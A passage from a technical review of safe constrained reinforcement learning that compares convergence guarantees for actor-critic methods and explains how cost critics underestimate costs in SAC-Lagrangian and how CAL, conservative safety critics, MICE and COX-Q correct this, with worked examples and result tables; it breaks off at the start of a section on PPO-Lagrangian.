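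*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) analyses the last iterate of a general pair of fast and slow learners. Its bound on the fast learner's distance from its moving target includes a lag of order α_n/β_n, the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one. If the slow step is 1/n and the fast step is n^(−2/3), this lag shrinks as n^(−1/3). Fluctuations from noise scale with the square root of the fast step, so they shrink at the same rate. The tracking error then falls as n^(−1/3) with probability one, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, it is about 0.01 after a million updates.

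Singh and colleagues obtain a faster rate, about n^(−1/2), for an actor-critic algorithm whose policy parameters have fixed upper and lower limits. The parameters move to a limit and stay there, and the critic's target stops changing as they approach it. "Projected" in the title refers to these limits. The analysis has no cost constraint or multiplier, so a constrained method would need a third timescale.

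### Critics that learn more slowly than the policy

The usual order imitates policy iteration, a classical planning method that evaluates a policy completely, improves it, and evaluates it again. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, reversed the two step sizes and showed that the result imitates another classical method, value iteration. With the critic nearly frozen, the fast policy has time to concentrate on the action that looks best according to the critic's present estimates. The slow critic then sees updates of the form

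V(s) ← V(s) + β_n (min over a of E[c + γV(s′)] − V(s))

where c is here the cost that the agent wants to minimise. Repeated application of this rule leads to the optimal value without ever evaluating a fixed policy. For unconstrained discounted problems with a lookup table, Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the critic comes within any chosen distance of the optimal value, provided that the limits on the policy parameters are wide enough to allow nearly deterministic choices.

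Both orders were tested in grid worlds for 100 million steps, with five runs of each. Value error is the Euclidean distance between the learned and optimal values over all states. The second column of the table gives the decay exponent of the critic's step size, first for the usual order and then for the reversed one. A higher exponent means smaller steps.

| States | Critic's exponent (usual / reversed) | Value error (usual / reversed) | Average reward (usual / reversed) |
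|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 / 1 | 79.3 / 17.6 | 91.6 / 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 41.3 / 41.5 | 91.7 / 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 80.9 / 21.9 | 91.7 / 91.7 |
| 400 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 24.8 / 23.4 | 86.5 / 86.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 370.1 / 155.5 | 88.7 / 88.8 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues find neither order clearly better. The reversed order had a much lower value error in three of the five rows, but its critic also took much smaller steps in those rows. Where the two critics had the same exponent, their errors were almost equal. The advantage therefore probably comes from the lower noise of small steps rather than from the order of the learners. Rewards hardly differed. In a further test with neural networks and 10,000 states, the errors were 8,029 and 7,900, or about 80 per state, compared with less than 4 per state for the lookup tables. Function approximation therefore affected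 the error far more than which learner was faster.

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) applied the reversed order to constrained problems. Its constrained natural critic-actor algorithm updates the policy fastest, the critic more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy and critic step sizes both shrink as n^(−0.5), but the policy's has an extra factor of √(log n), which is only about 3.7 after a million updates. The critic's average squared error falls as t^(−0.5), up to logarithms, so reducing it to ε takes about ε^(−2) samples, compared with ε^(−2.5) in the three-timescale analysis.

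The new bound improves on the older one only for very long runs, because it contains log³ t where the older one has log t. With every constant set to one, the new bound is about 2.6 after a million updates, compared with about 0.055 for the older one, and it becomes the smaller of the two only after roughly 10^39 updates. Both are upper limits, and actual errors may behave quite differently. The exponent 0.5 is again just outside the range in which the squared step sizes have a finite sum, but here a slightly larger exponent restores the condition and barely worsens the rate.

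In the paper's experiments, every algorithm met the cost limit of 0.2 on two of three Safety-Gym tasks. On the third, in which a simulated ant runs in a circle, only the natural-gradient method with the usual order exceeded it. This is weak evidence that a slow critic does not necessarily make a constrained algorithm less safe.

In the limit of the 2022 analysis, a slow critic reaches the optimal value, which is also close to the current policy's value because the policy is nearly optimal by then. Earlier in training, the critic may match neither value. Suppose an agent with one state can choose between costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per step, with γ = 0.99, and its critic starts at zero. A fast policy soon settles on the lower-cost action, whose true value is 10, while the critic is still close to zero. The policy is already optimal, but using the critic's output as a safety estimate would greatly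 understate the cost.

The 2025 bound measures the critic against the current policy rather than the optimal one. The paper first proves that the policy's expected updates shrink, so the critic's target eventually almost stops moving. The critic can therefore meet this standard even though it is slower than the policy.

In a constrained problem, "optimal" refers to the combined objective at the current Lagrange multiplier. A slow critic of that objective therefore approaches the best achievable balance of reward and cost, not the optimal safety value. To approach the latter, a critic would have to learn from the safety equation and from a policy that minimises danger alone.

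### Global guarantees and how they control critic error

A local optimum may still be a poor policy. Zeng and colleagues proved convergence to the global optimum for discounted problems with lookup tables, but their method needs ε^(−6) samples, according to the 2023 three-timescale paper. Later work provides global guarantees for parametrised policies, but makes stronger assumptions about them.

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* that both the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation decrease as 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. This rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems. An earlier result for the same class of policies had a rate of T^(−1/5). At one million steps, the two rates correspond to 0.001 and 0.063.

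The algorithm removes tracking lag by holding the policy and the multiplier fixed in each round while it trains its critics, which restart from zero and receive H updates on new data. One critic estimates the value of the reward and another that of the constraint, so this theorem does cover a separate safety critic. The algorithm then computes a natural policy gradient and updates the policy and the multiplier once. Both updates use a step of 1/√T, so there is no timescale separation between them. According to Xu and colleagues, violations fade slowly if the multiplier's step is too small, and the policy updates become too noisy if it is too large.

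H has to be short, or the policy would get too few updates. Xu and colleagues set it to about the square of the mixing time, the number of steps that the state distribution needs to forget where it started. Short training would normally leave a biased critic, because successive states resemble one another. To avoid this, the algorithm uses multi-level Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Draw a level Q, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
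2. Follow the policy for 2^Q steps, or for a single step if 2^Q exceeds a maximum length.
3. Take the estimate from the first step. If 2^Q is within the maximum, add 2^Q times the difference between the average over all 2^Q steps and the average over the first half.

Level Q occurs with probability 2^(−Q), which cancels the factor 2^Q. Averaged over the random draw, the differences add up to the estimate from the longest run. With a maximum of 1,024 steps, the estimate has the same bias as a 1,024-step average but needs only about ten steps in expectation.

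This makes the critic's errors nearly unbiased, but not small. The bound on its mean squared error includes a term, the mixing time divided by H, that does not shrink as T grows. Errors in opposite directions cancel over many policy updates, so the algorithm can converge even though the critic is always noisy. The guarantee is much less useful for a safety filter, which relies on the critic's output at a single moment.

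If the designer does not know the mixing time, the rate becomes T^(−(0.5−ε)) for a chosen ε, but only when T exceeds roughly the mixing time raised to the power 2/ε. With a mixing time of 10 and ε = 0.1, T must exceed roughly 10^20 steps. The limits of the policy class and the critic's features also leave an error that more data does not remove.

The violation in this theorem is a signed average over all the policies in the run. If the limit is 10 and expected cost alternates between 5 and 15, the average violation is zero even though half the policies are unsafe. Last-iterate guarantees rule out this outcome. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani et al., 2025) proves one for C-PG, a policy-gradient method without a learned critic. The guarantee covers several constraints and continuous states and actions. The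 proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that any policy with a small gradient is close to globally optimal.

C-PG subtracts (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian, which damps the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is then the constraint violation divided by ω, or zero if there is no violation. The damping adds stability, but a positive multiplier now requires some violation, which biases the solution. For example, if λ must be 2 and ω = 0.1, the regularised solution exceeds the limit by 0.2. A smaller ω reduces this bias but also weakens the damping.

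The table compares the guarantees for constrained methods that learn a critic. Rates leave out logarithmic factors.

| Result | Setting | Guarantee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar (2005) | Average cost, lookup table | Asymptotic convergence | None |
| Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012) | Average cost, function approximation | Asymptotic convergence | None |
| Chow and colleagues | Discounted cost with a risk constraint, linear critic | Last iterate, local optimum | None |
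| Zeng and colleagues | Discounted cost, lookup table | Global optimum | ε^(−6) samples |
| Three-timescale analysis | Average cost, linear critic | Best iterate, stationary point for the policy | ε^(−2.5) samples |
| Constrained natural critic-actor | Average reward, linear critic | Average critic error for the current policy | ε^(−2) samples |
| Xu and colleagues | Average reward, linear critics | Average over iterates, global optimum up to approximation error | 1/√T for reward and violation |

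### Assumptions that deep implementations break

Deep implementations usually keep their learning rates fixed or reduce them only slightly. The ratio α_n/β_n then stays constant, as does the part of Singh and colleagues' bound that measures lag, and the noise does not fade. Xu and colleagues show that fixed steps are compatible with a guarantee, but their steps depend on the length of the run, and their critic restarts for every policy. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update, so the ratio of two nominal learning rates no longer gives the ratio of the actual learning speeds.

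The proofs also require the critic to have a single target for each policy and to move toward it on average. Lookup tables and suitable linear critics meet this requirement. A neural network may have several resting points or none, which is why Bhatnagar and colleagues consider their own function-approximation experiments less conclusive. Without a unique target x*(y), the first substitution in the proof fails no matter how fast the critic learns.

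Even some linear results have conditions that are hard to meet. The natural-gradient proofs in Panda and Bhatnagar's 2023 and 2025 papers require every state-action pair to provide information about every direction in which the policy parameters could change. Each pair provides information about only one direction, so no policy with two or more parameters can satisfy this condition as written. Xu and colleagues require this property only on average over states and actions, which is much more reasonable.

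Another common assumption is that the parameters stay bounded. Singh and colleagues point out that individual samples can push a critic far away even when its average update is a contraction. Theoretical algorithms prevent this by projecting the parameters back into a fixed region after each update, but deep implementations seldom do this with network weights. If the multiplier has a ceiling below the value needed to enforce the constraint, the policy may keep violating it. Chow and colleagues double the ceiling whenever the multiplier converges to it. Xu and colleagues derive the ceiling from the margin by which some policy is known to satisfy the constraint, but designers often don't know this margin.

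The average-cost theorems also assume that the agent keeps returning to all parts of the environment under every policy. An unrecoverable crash violates this assumption. Simulators avoid this problem by resetting after a failure, but the critic then estimates how often failures occur over many restarts, not whether the agent can stay safe forever from its current state. Reachability methods therefore need their own convergence proofs.

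Finally, most of these proofs require data from the current policy. The three-timescale algorithm draws each action from the latest policy and discards the transition after one update. A replay buffer supplies states from a mixture of old policies, so the averages used in the proof no longer describe the critic's updates. Bhatnagar and colleagues' lookup-table proof allows states to come from any fixed distribution, but it requires a new action from the current policy and a new next state for each critic update. This is easy in a simulator that can start from any state but usually impossible with a robot's stored experience.

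## SAC-Lagrangian and the exploitation of underestimated costs

Convergence proofs treat a critic's error as noise that averages out, lag that shrinks, or a fixed limit on what the critic can represent. SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy algorithm with neural-network critics, adds another kind of error. Its policy update favours actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated by chance, so the policy concentrates on the critic's errors.

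### The algorithm step by step

Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in 2018, adds an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for random actions and so encourages exploration. SAC also trains two reward critics and uses the smaller of their outputs, because a policy that maximises a noisy reward estimate tends to pick actions whose reward is overestimated.

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier λ. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give pseudocode for an extended version. Without the extensions, training repeats these steps:

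1. The agent takes an action from its current policy and stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. It changes the policy to raise Q_r − λQ_c plus the entropy bonus, where Q_r is the smaller reward estimate and Q_c is the cost estimate. The update follows the critics' gradients with respect to the action.
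4. It moves the cost critic toward c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in s′ and a target network supplies Q_c. The reward critics get a similar update.
5. It raises λ if the average of Q_c over the batch exceeds the limit d. Otherwise it lowers λ, but never below zero.
6. It moves each target network a small fraction of the way toward its critic.

The cost critic's output guides the policy in step 3, forms part of the critic's own target in step 4 and controls the multiplier in step 5. An error in that output can therefore affect all three learners.

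The critic estimates a discounted cost, whereas designers usually set a limit per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* converts one to the other with

d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. Its navigation tasks have T = 400, γ = 0.975 and an episode limit of 10, which gives d ≈ 1.0. The formula assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. On that assumption, a critic that is too low by only 0.3 allows an episode cost of about 13 before its estimate reaches the limit.

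### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose that ten actions are available in a state and each has a true cost of 1. The critic's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.2. The smallest of ten standard normal draws averages −1.54, so the lowest estimate averages 1 − 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.69. A policy that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost therefore has an average predicted cost of 0.69 but a true cost of 1. The lowest estimate averages 0.89 with two actions and 0.50 with a hundred.

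In general, if the errors ε_a have mean zero,

E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

The smallest estimate is never larger than the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost. That action's estimate equals its true cost on average, so the smallest estimate averages no more than the lowest true cost.

SAC-Lagrangian changes the policy gradually rather than searching directly for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the multiplier λ sets the weight of estimated cost relative to reward. Suppose the ten actions also differ in reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the policy picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its estimated cost. The average cost estimate of the chosen action is 1.00 when λ = 0, 0.78 when λ = 1 and 0.71 when λ = 3. The bias is therefore worst when λ is high, which usually means the agent has been violating the constraint.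 Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, also expect the bias to appear mainly during violations, when the policy update minimises the estimated cost.

Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. If the estimate for the policy's chosen action in s′ is 0.31 too low, the target for the preceding state is 0.31γ too low. If the same selection error arose in every state and nothing corrected it, the total underestimate would approach 0.31γ/(1 − γ), which is about 2.8 for γ = 0.9 and about 30 for γ = 0.99. Both figures exceed the true cost in the example, so they describe an extreme case. In practice, the agent tries the underestimated actions and the new data raise their estimates, but only after the agent has incurred the cost.

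Wu and colleagues measured the error of SAC-Lagrangian's critic on two tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

Off-policy learning makes the problem worse, because the buffer may contain few examples of the actions that the current policy prefers. But the bias can also occur without a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two on-policy algorithms, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian method with PID control, and found consistent underestimation in several environments. These checks measure the critic's total error, so tracking lag and low initial estimates may account for part of it.

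### Why a faster critic is not enough

Raising the critic's learning rate helps it reach its target sooner, but the target contains the selection error, and noisier estimates make that error larger. If ten actions had independent fluctuations as large as those in the one-state model with random costs, choosing the lowest estimate would add an underestimate of about 1.4 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 4.3 at a rate of 1. The higher rate would therefore reduce lag by 0.9 but increase selection error by nearly 3.

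Another way to speed up learning is to make more updates per environment step. Wu and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, and on PointButton2, a navigation task with obstacles. For the baseline algorithms, the extra updates improved reward but not constraint satisfaction. The updates trained the policy as well as the critic, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training the critic faster, but it does show that extra training on the same data does not reliably improve constraint satisfaction.

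### Why cost errors do more harm than reward errors

Cost estimates have to be correct in absolute terms because the multiplier's update compares them with a fixed limit. A reward critic can be quite wrong and still be useful, since the best action stays the same if, for example, every reward estimate is 5 too high.

Suppose the limit is 1.0, the true cost is 1.2 and the critic's estimate is 0.9. The multiplier falls when it should rise, so cost counts for less in the policy's objective and the policy may become even more dangerous. If the critic is always 0.3 too low, the multiplier starts to rise only when the true cost passes 1.3. An overestimate makes the policy too cautious.

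*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how critic errors affect the policy's update. The setting is offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset, and the safety critic estimates the safety value rather than expected cost. However, the paper's result for updates that follow a critic's gradient does not depend on which quantity the critic estimates, so it also helps to explain step 3 of SAC-Lagrangian.

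Only differences in the critic's error between actions affect this type of update, because an error that is the same for every action in a state does not change the gradient. Keswani and colleagues prove that the update's bias is at most proportional to the spread of the critic's average error across actions, and that its variance is at most proportional to the variance of the critic's error. The bounds also grow with the weight on the critic's output. In SAC-Lagrangian this weight is λ, so a high multiplier amplifies errors in the cost gradient. A uniform underestimate pushes λ in the wrong direction but leaves the policy's gradient unchanged at a given λ, while an uneven one also misdirects the policy.

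Errors can do far more damage in advantage-weighted regression, a common offline method. It trains the policy to copy actions from the dataset, giving each a weight of exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the average and τ is a temperature. If A has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the variance of the update is proportional to

e^(σ²/τ²) (e^(σ²/τ²) − 1)

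When σ doubles from τ to 2τ, this factor rises from 4.7 to about 2,900. The bound for a gradient-following update rises only fourfold.

Implementations usually cap the weights, which limits the variance but introduces bias. Keswani and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with a capped version of advantage-weighted regression on two tasks. The capped version exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while the gradient-based method stayed below it. The theorem describes a single update of a given policy, so it does not cover the repeated selection of actions whose costs are underestimated. Their method trains its critics independently of the policy, whereas in SAC-Lagrangian the critics and the policy affect each other throughout training.

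### CAL: an upper confidence bound and an extra penalty

Wu and colleagues introduced Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) in 2024 to correct SAC-Lagrangian's underestimation and stabilise its multiplier. CAL trains several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. In the policy and multiplier updates, it replaces the single cost estimate with an upper confidence bound:

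Q_UCB = (mean of the critics) + k × (standard deviation of the critics)

Suppose four critics estimate a cost of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.19, so k = 0.5 gives a bound of 1.09. If the limit is 1.05, updating λ with the mean would lower it, but updating it with the bound raises it.

In the ten-action example, averaging an ensemble of four critics with independent errors reduces the underestimation, raising the expected minimum from 0.69 to 0.85. Adding k times the standard deviation raises it further, to about 0.92 with k = 0.5 and about 1.07 with k = 2, which is above the true cost. CAL used four critics for the MuJoCo robot simulations and six for Safety-Gym, with k = 0.5 on all but one task.

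In practice, critics that learn from the same data have correlated errors, so the benefit is smaller than in this calculation. The standard deviation also does not reflect errors that all the critics share. On PointButton2, the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from the task's sparse costs.

Deliberately overestimating costs rules out some safe policies, possibly including the one with the highest return. If Q_UCB is never below the true cost, every policy that satisfies the limit according to Q_UCB is safe, but a safe policy can still exceed the limit according to Q_UCB. The agent may also never collect the data that would correct the overestimates, because it avoids the actions that seem too costly.

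CAL lets the safety margin shrink as the critics learn. If the policy stays in one region for long enough, the agent collects more data there, the critics' estimates converge, and their standard deviation falls. The bound then approaches the true cost, so the policy can move closer to the real limit. This works only if the policy does not swing between safe and unsafe behaviour.

#### The augmented Lagrangian

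To reduce such swings, CAL adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. Let μ be the strength of the penalty. The policy then maximises

E[Q_r] − λ(E[Q_UCB] − d) − (μ/2)(E[Q_UCB] − d)²

as long as λ/μ > d − E[Q_UCB]. Otherwise the estimated cost is far enough below the limit for the policy to maximise E[Q_r] alone. The policy's gradient has the same form as before, but with λ replaced by an effective multiplier:

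λ_eff = max{0, λ + μ(E[Q_UCB] − d)}

With λ = 2, μ = 10 and d = 1, an estimated cost of 1.3 gives λ_eff = 5, an estimate of 0.9 gives 1, and an estimate of 0.7 gives 0. The weight on cost therefore responds at once when the estimate crosses the limit, while λ changes slowly. It also falls at once when the policy becomes safe, so a multiplier left high by earlier violations does not make the policy needlessly cautious.

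The three-variable model of the critic, policy and multiplier shows how much this can help. The penalty adds μy to the multiplier term in the policy's update, where y is the critic's estimate of cost minus the limit. Repeating the stability calculation gives

η < (m + μ)(κ + αm)

instead of η < m(κ + αm). With m = 1 and μ = 10, the multiplier's learning rate η can be eleven times higher before the system becomes unstable. For the slowest critic in the earlier example, the limit rises from 0.011 to 0.121, so the growing oscillations at η = 0.015 become shrinking ones. The penalty does not correct a biased critic, however. If the estimate is always 0.3 too low, the model still settles with the true cost 0.3 above the limit, so CAL needs the ensemble as well.

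Wu and colleagues justify the penalty with an "energy" argument. They define the energy of the learning system as

‖dπ/dt‖² + ½(dλ/dt)²

which is large when the policy and the multiplier are changing quickly. The penalty acts like friction. If μ is large enough, the energy falls steadily once the policy is near a local optimum, so the oscillations die away. The proof assumes continuous time and treats the estimated cost as a fixed function of the policy, which leaves out tracking lag. The local optimum may also be a poor one.

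#### Results

In the experiments, the upper bound gradually approached the true cost, and the critics' standard deviation decayed toward zero, as expected from the argument. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on two Safety-Gym tasks the final policy still exceeded the limit. A very large k reduced reward. Removing the quadratic penalty caused severe oscillations, while making it too strong made reward improve more slowly.

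CAL outperformed three off-policy baselines on Safety-Gym and on speed-limited robot tasks when data were limited. It achieved rewards comparable to those of on-policy methods with far fewer samples, although IPO, one of these methods, achieved higher rewards on several Safety-Gym tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the cost limit on every task. In the main comparison, CAL usually made 20 updates per environment step, more than most of the baselines did. The separate test with extra updates suggests that this difference alone does not explain why CAL satisfied the constraints better.

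Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy adjusted bids to maximise advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, and each week produced 51.2 million bidding records. The table shows the third and fourth weeks. Payments are in normalised units, and the violation rate measures failures to meet the targets.

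| Method | Week 3 payments | Week 3 violations | Week 4 payments | Week 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC with PID control of λ | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks. But its advantage in payments was much larger than its advantage in safety, and its violation rate was still above 17%.

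### Conservative critics for unfamiliar actions

An earlier correction changes the critic's training objective instead of adding a margin to its output. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. To the usual temporal-difference loss they add

α × (average Q_c over actions in the data − average Q_c over actions from the current policy)

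where α here sets the strength of the correction. Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions that are common in the data. For a critic stored as a lookup table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q_c(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1)

where π_data(a|s) is the frequency of the action in the data. With α = 0.1, an action that the policy chooses three times as often as the data do gets an extra 0.2. If the policy and the data choose actions equally often, the correction is zero. The method therefore targets the actions that are most likely to cause exploitation, those that the policy has begun to favour but for which there is little evidence. Individual estimates can fall below the target, but the average over the policy's own actions cannot.

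The agent also uses the critic to screen actions before taking them. It samples from its policy up to 100 times until it finds an action whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold ε. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If recent failures exceed χ, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent usually falls back on the action with the lowest estimate. This rule makes exploration stricter after failures, using observed outcomes as well as the critic.

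Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate of an action's relative danger, δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε_C is the largest expected increase in danger that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Overestimation lowers the bound, but with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε_C. Unless ε_C is below about 0.0007 or the overestimate offsets it, the bound exceeds 1 and does not constrain the probability.

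Bharadhwaj and colleagues respond to the objection that caution prevents learning with a convergence theorem. The gap between the policy's return and the optimal return shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, apart from a term proportional to the average multiplier over the run. They argue that this term stays under control because the multiplier keeps decreasing. But if the constraint keeps limiting the reward, the multiplier settles at a positive value and the term does not vanish.

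Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that their method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with competitive task performance, across five simulated robot tasks involving navigation, manipulation and walking. The agent still has to fail a few times, because failures are its only source of information about danger.

### A memory of dangerous states

Gao and colleagues raise cost estimates only near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the most recently visited of these states and adds an artificial "intrinsic" cost to new states that resemble them.

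To measure resemblance, MICE compresses each state with a fixed random projection and finds its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. A neighbour at distance l contributes

0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and the intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum. An exact match contributes 1. Ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1 give an intrinsic cost of 0.95, compared with 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. These figures are before normalisation.

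The critic's target becomes c + bc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′), where c_I is the intrinsic cost and b is its weight. After each update, MICE compares the critic's estimate with the discounted costs that the agent actually incurred, then raises b if the estimate was too low and lowers it if it was too high. This addresses the objection to overestimation, because states far from any dangerous state in memory get almost no extra cost, and the extra cost shrinks if the critic starts to overestimate costs.

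The weight also contains a factor γ^n, where n is the number of updates. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000. The intrinsic cost therefore eventually disappears, which Gao and colleagues use to prove that a lookup-table critic converges. But the correction fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the critic still underestimates the cost, so it provides almost no protection if the policy moves into a new dangerous region late in training.

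Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robot tasks, with ten million training steps and six random seeds. MICE greatly reduced violations, with returns similar to or better than the baselines', and kept the robots within the cost limit throughout training. The critic's estimates also moved close to the true costs. Because the tests used MICE with on-policy algorithms, they do not show how well it would correct a critic trained from a large replay buffer.

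Gao and colleagues' tests with constant costs help to explain the improvement. When they replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Keswani and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because a constant only makes the limit stricter and does not help the policy distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

The other comparison used the larger output of two cost critics, mirroring SAC's treatment of reward. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, but even independent critics would leave some. In the ten-action example, if the larger of two independent estimates is used for each action, the lowest of the ten results is still more than 0.1 too low on average.

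### COX-Q: truncated estimates and limited exploration

COX-Q, published in March 2026, keeps CAL's quadratic penalty but changes the critics and the way the agent explores. Each of its five critics estimates quantiles of the cost distribution, such as the median and values near the extremes, rather than only the average cost. The algorithm pools the quantiles from all five critics, sorts them and discards the lowest ones. For example, if the pooled estimates are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, discarding the lowest two raises their mean from 4.5 to 5.5.

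This truncation counteracts underestimation, but it can suppress learning when costs and rewards are rare. COX-Q therefore uses cost truncation only in its speed-limited robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, it keeps all the quantiles, and the policy and the multiplier use a pessimistic estimate that emphasises the upper half of the cost distribution. With this version, the critic underestimated costs early in training, but its bias then approached zero. The baselines' estimates were either too pessimistic or unstable.

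To keep pessimism from stopping exploration, COX-Q collects data with a different policy from the one it is training. The exploration policy shifts the trained policy's average action in a direction that looks promising:

- Where the estimated cost is below the limit, it follows the gradient of an optimistic reward estimate.
- Where the estimated cost is above the limit, it adjusts the combined reward and cost gradient so that the step neither lowers the estimated reward nor raises the estimated cost.

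The algorithm also caps the size of the shift. For example, if the cost limit is 1.0, the estimated cost is 0.8, and each unit of shift adds 0.1, the largest permitted shift is two units. The algorithm lowers this cap further if recent costs in the buffer are too high.

These limits work only if the critic is reasonably accurate. In the example, if the true cost is already 1.0, the safe shift is zero, but the underestimate permits a shift of two units. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* acknowledges that the method does not control the cost of data collection effectively when the critic is unreliable, especially early in training. The limit based on recent costs gives some protection because it uses observed costs instead of the critic's estimates.

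In the speed-limited robot tasks, cost-limited exploration kept training costs below the limit, while the quantile critics accounted for most of the improvement in return. In navigation, the exploration method made little difference. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, so the method rarely had a conflict to resolve.

The comparison with CAL depends partly on the update schedule. The COX-Q experiments ran CAL with one update per environment step instead of 20, because the higher ratio quickly made it too cautious when costs were sparse. The COX-Q paper attributes CAL's original success with 20 updates to denser cost signals in tasks such as speed control. But Wu and colleagues also used 20 updates on Safety-Gym tasks with sparse costs, so cost density may not be the whole explanation.

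The final test used simulated driving with other vehicles that responded to the agent. The table gives the results of 2,000 test episodes per scenario and the number of collisions and road departures during training. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. ORAC is an earlier algorithm that also explores optimistically but does not limit the cost of that exploration. This version of ORAC uses the same type of critic as COX-Q.

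| Scenario | Outcome | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
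| | Test timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

ORAC timed out 887 times in the overtaking scenario, which shows how a policy can avoid collisions by failing to complete its task. COX-Q had almost the same number of collisions and no timeouts. COX-Q also had fewer test collisions than CAL in every scenario, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training. Each algorithm had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

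None of the algorithms came close to the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Since each unsafe event cost 10, that limit allowed one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q's best result was at the intersection, where 12 collisions and two departures from the road in 2,000 episodes gave an average cost of 0.07, seven times the limit.

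## PPO-Lagrangian and the oscillating multiplier

In SAC-Lagrangian, a cost critic whose estimates are too low also lowers the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this by updating the multiplier from the measured costs of completed episodes. It still needs a cost critic to estimate which actions led to those costs, and the multiplier can swing too high and too low even when the measurements are accurate.

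### What the multiplier's update uses

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements it in these steps:

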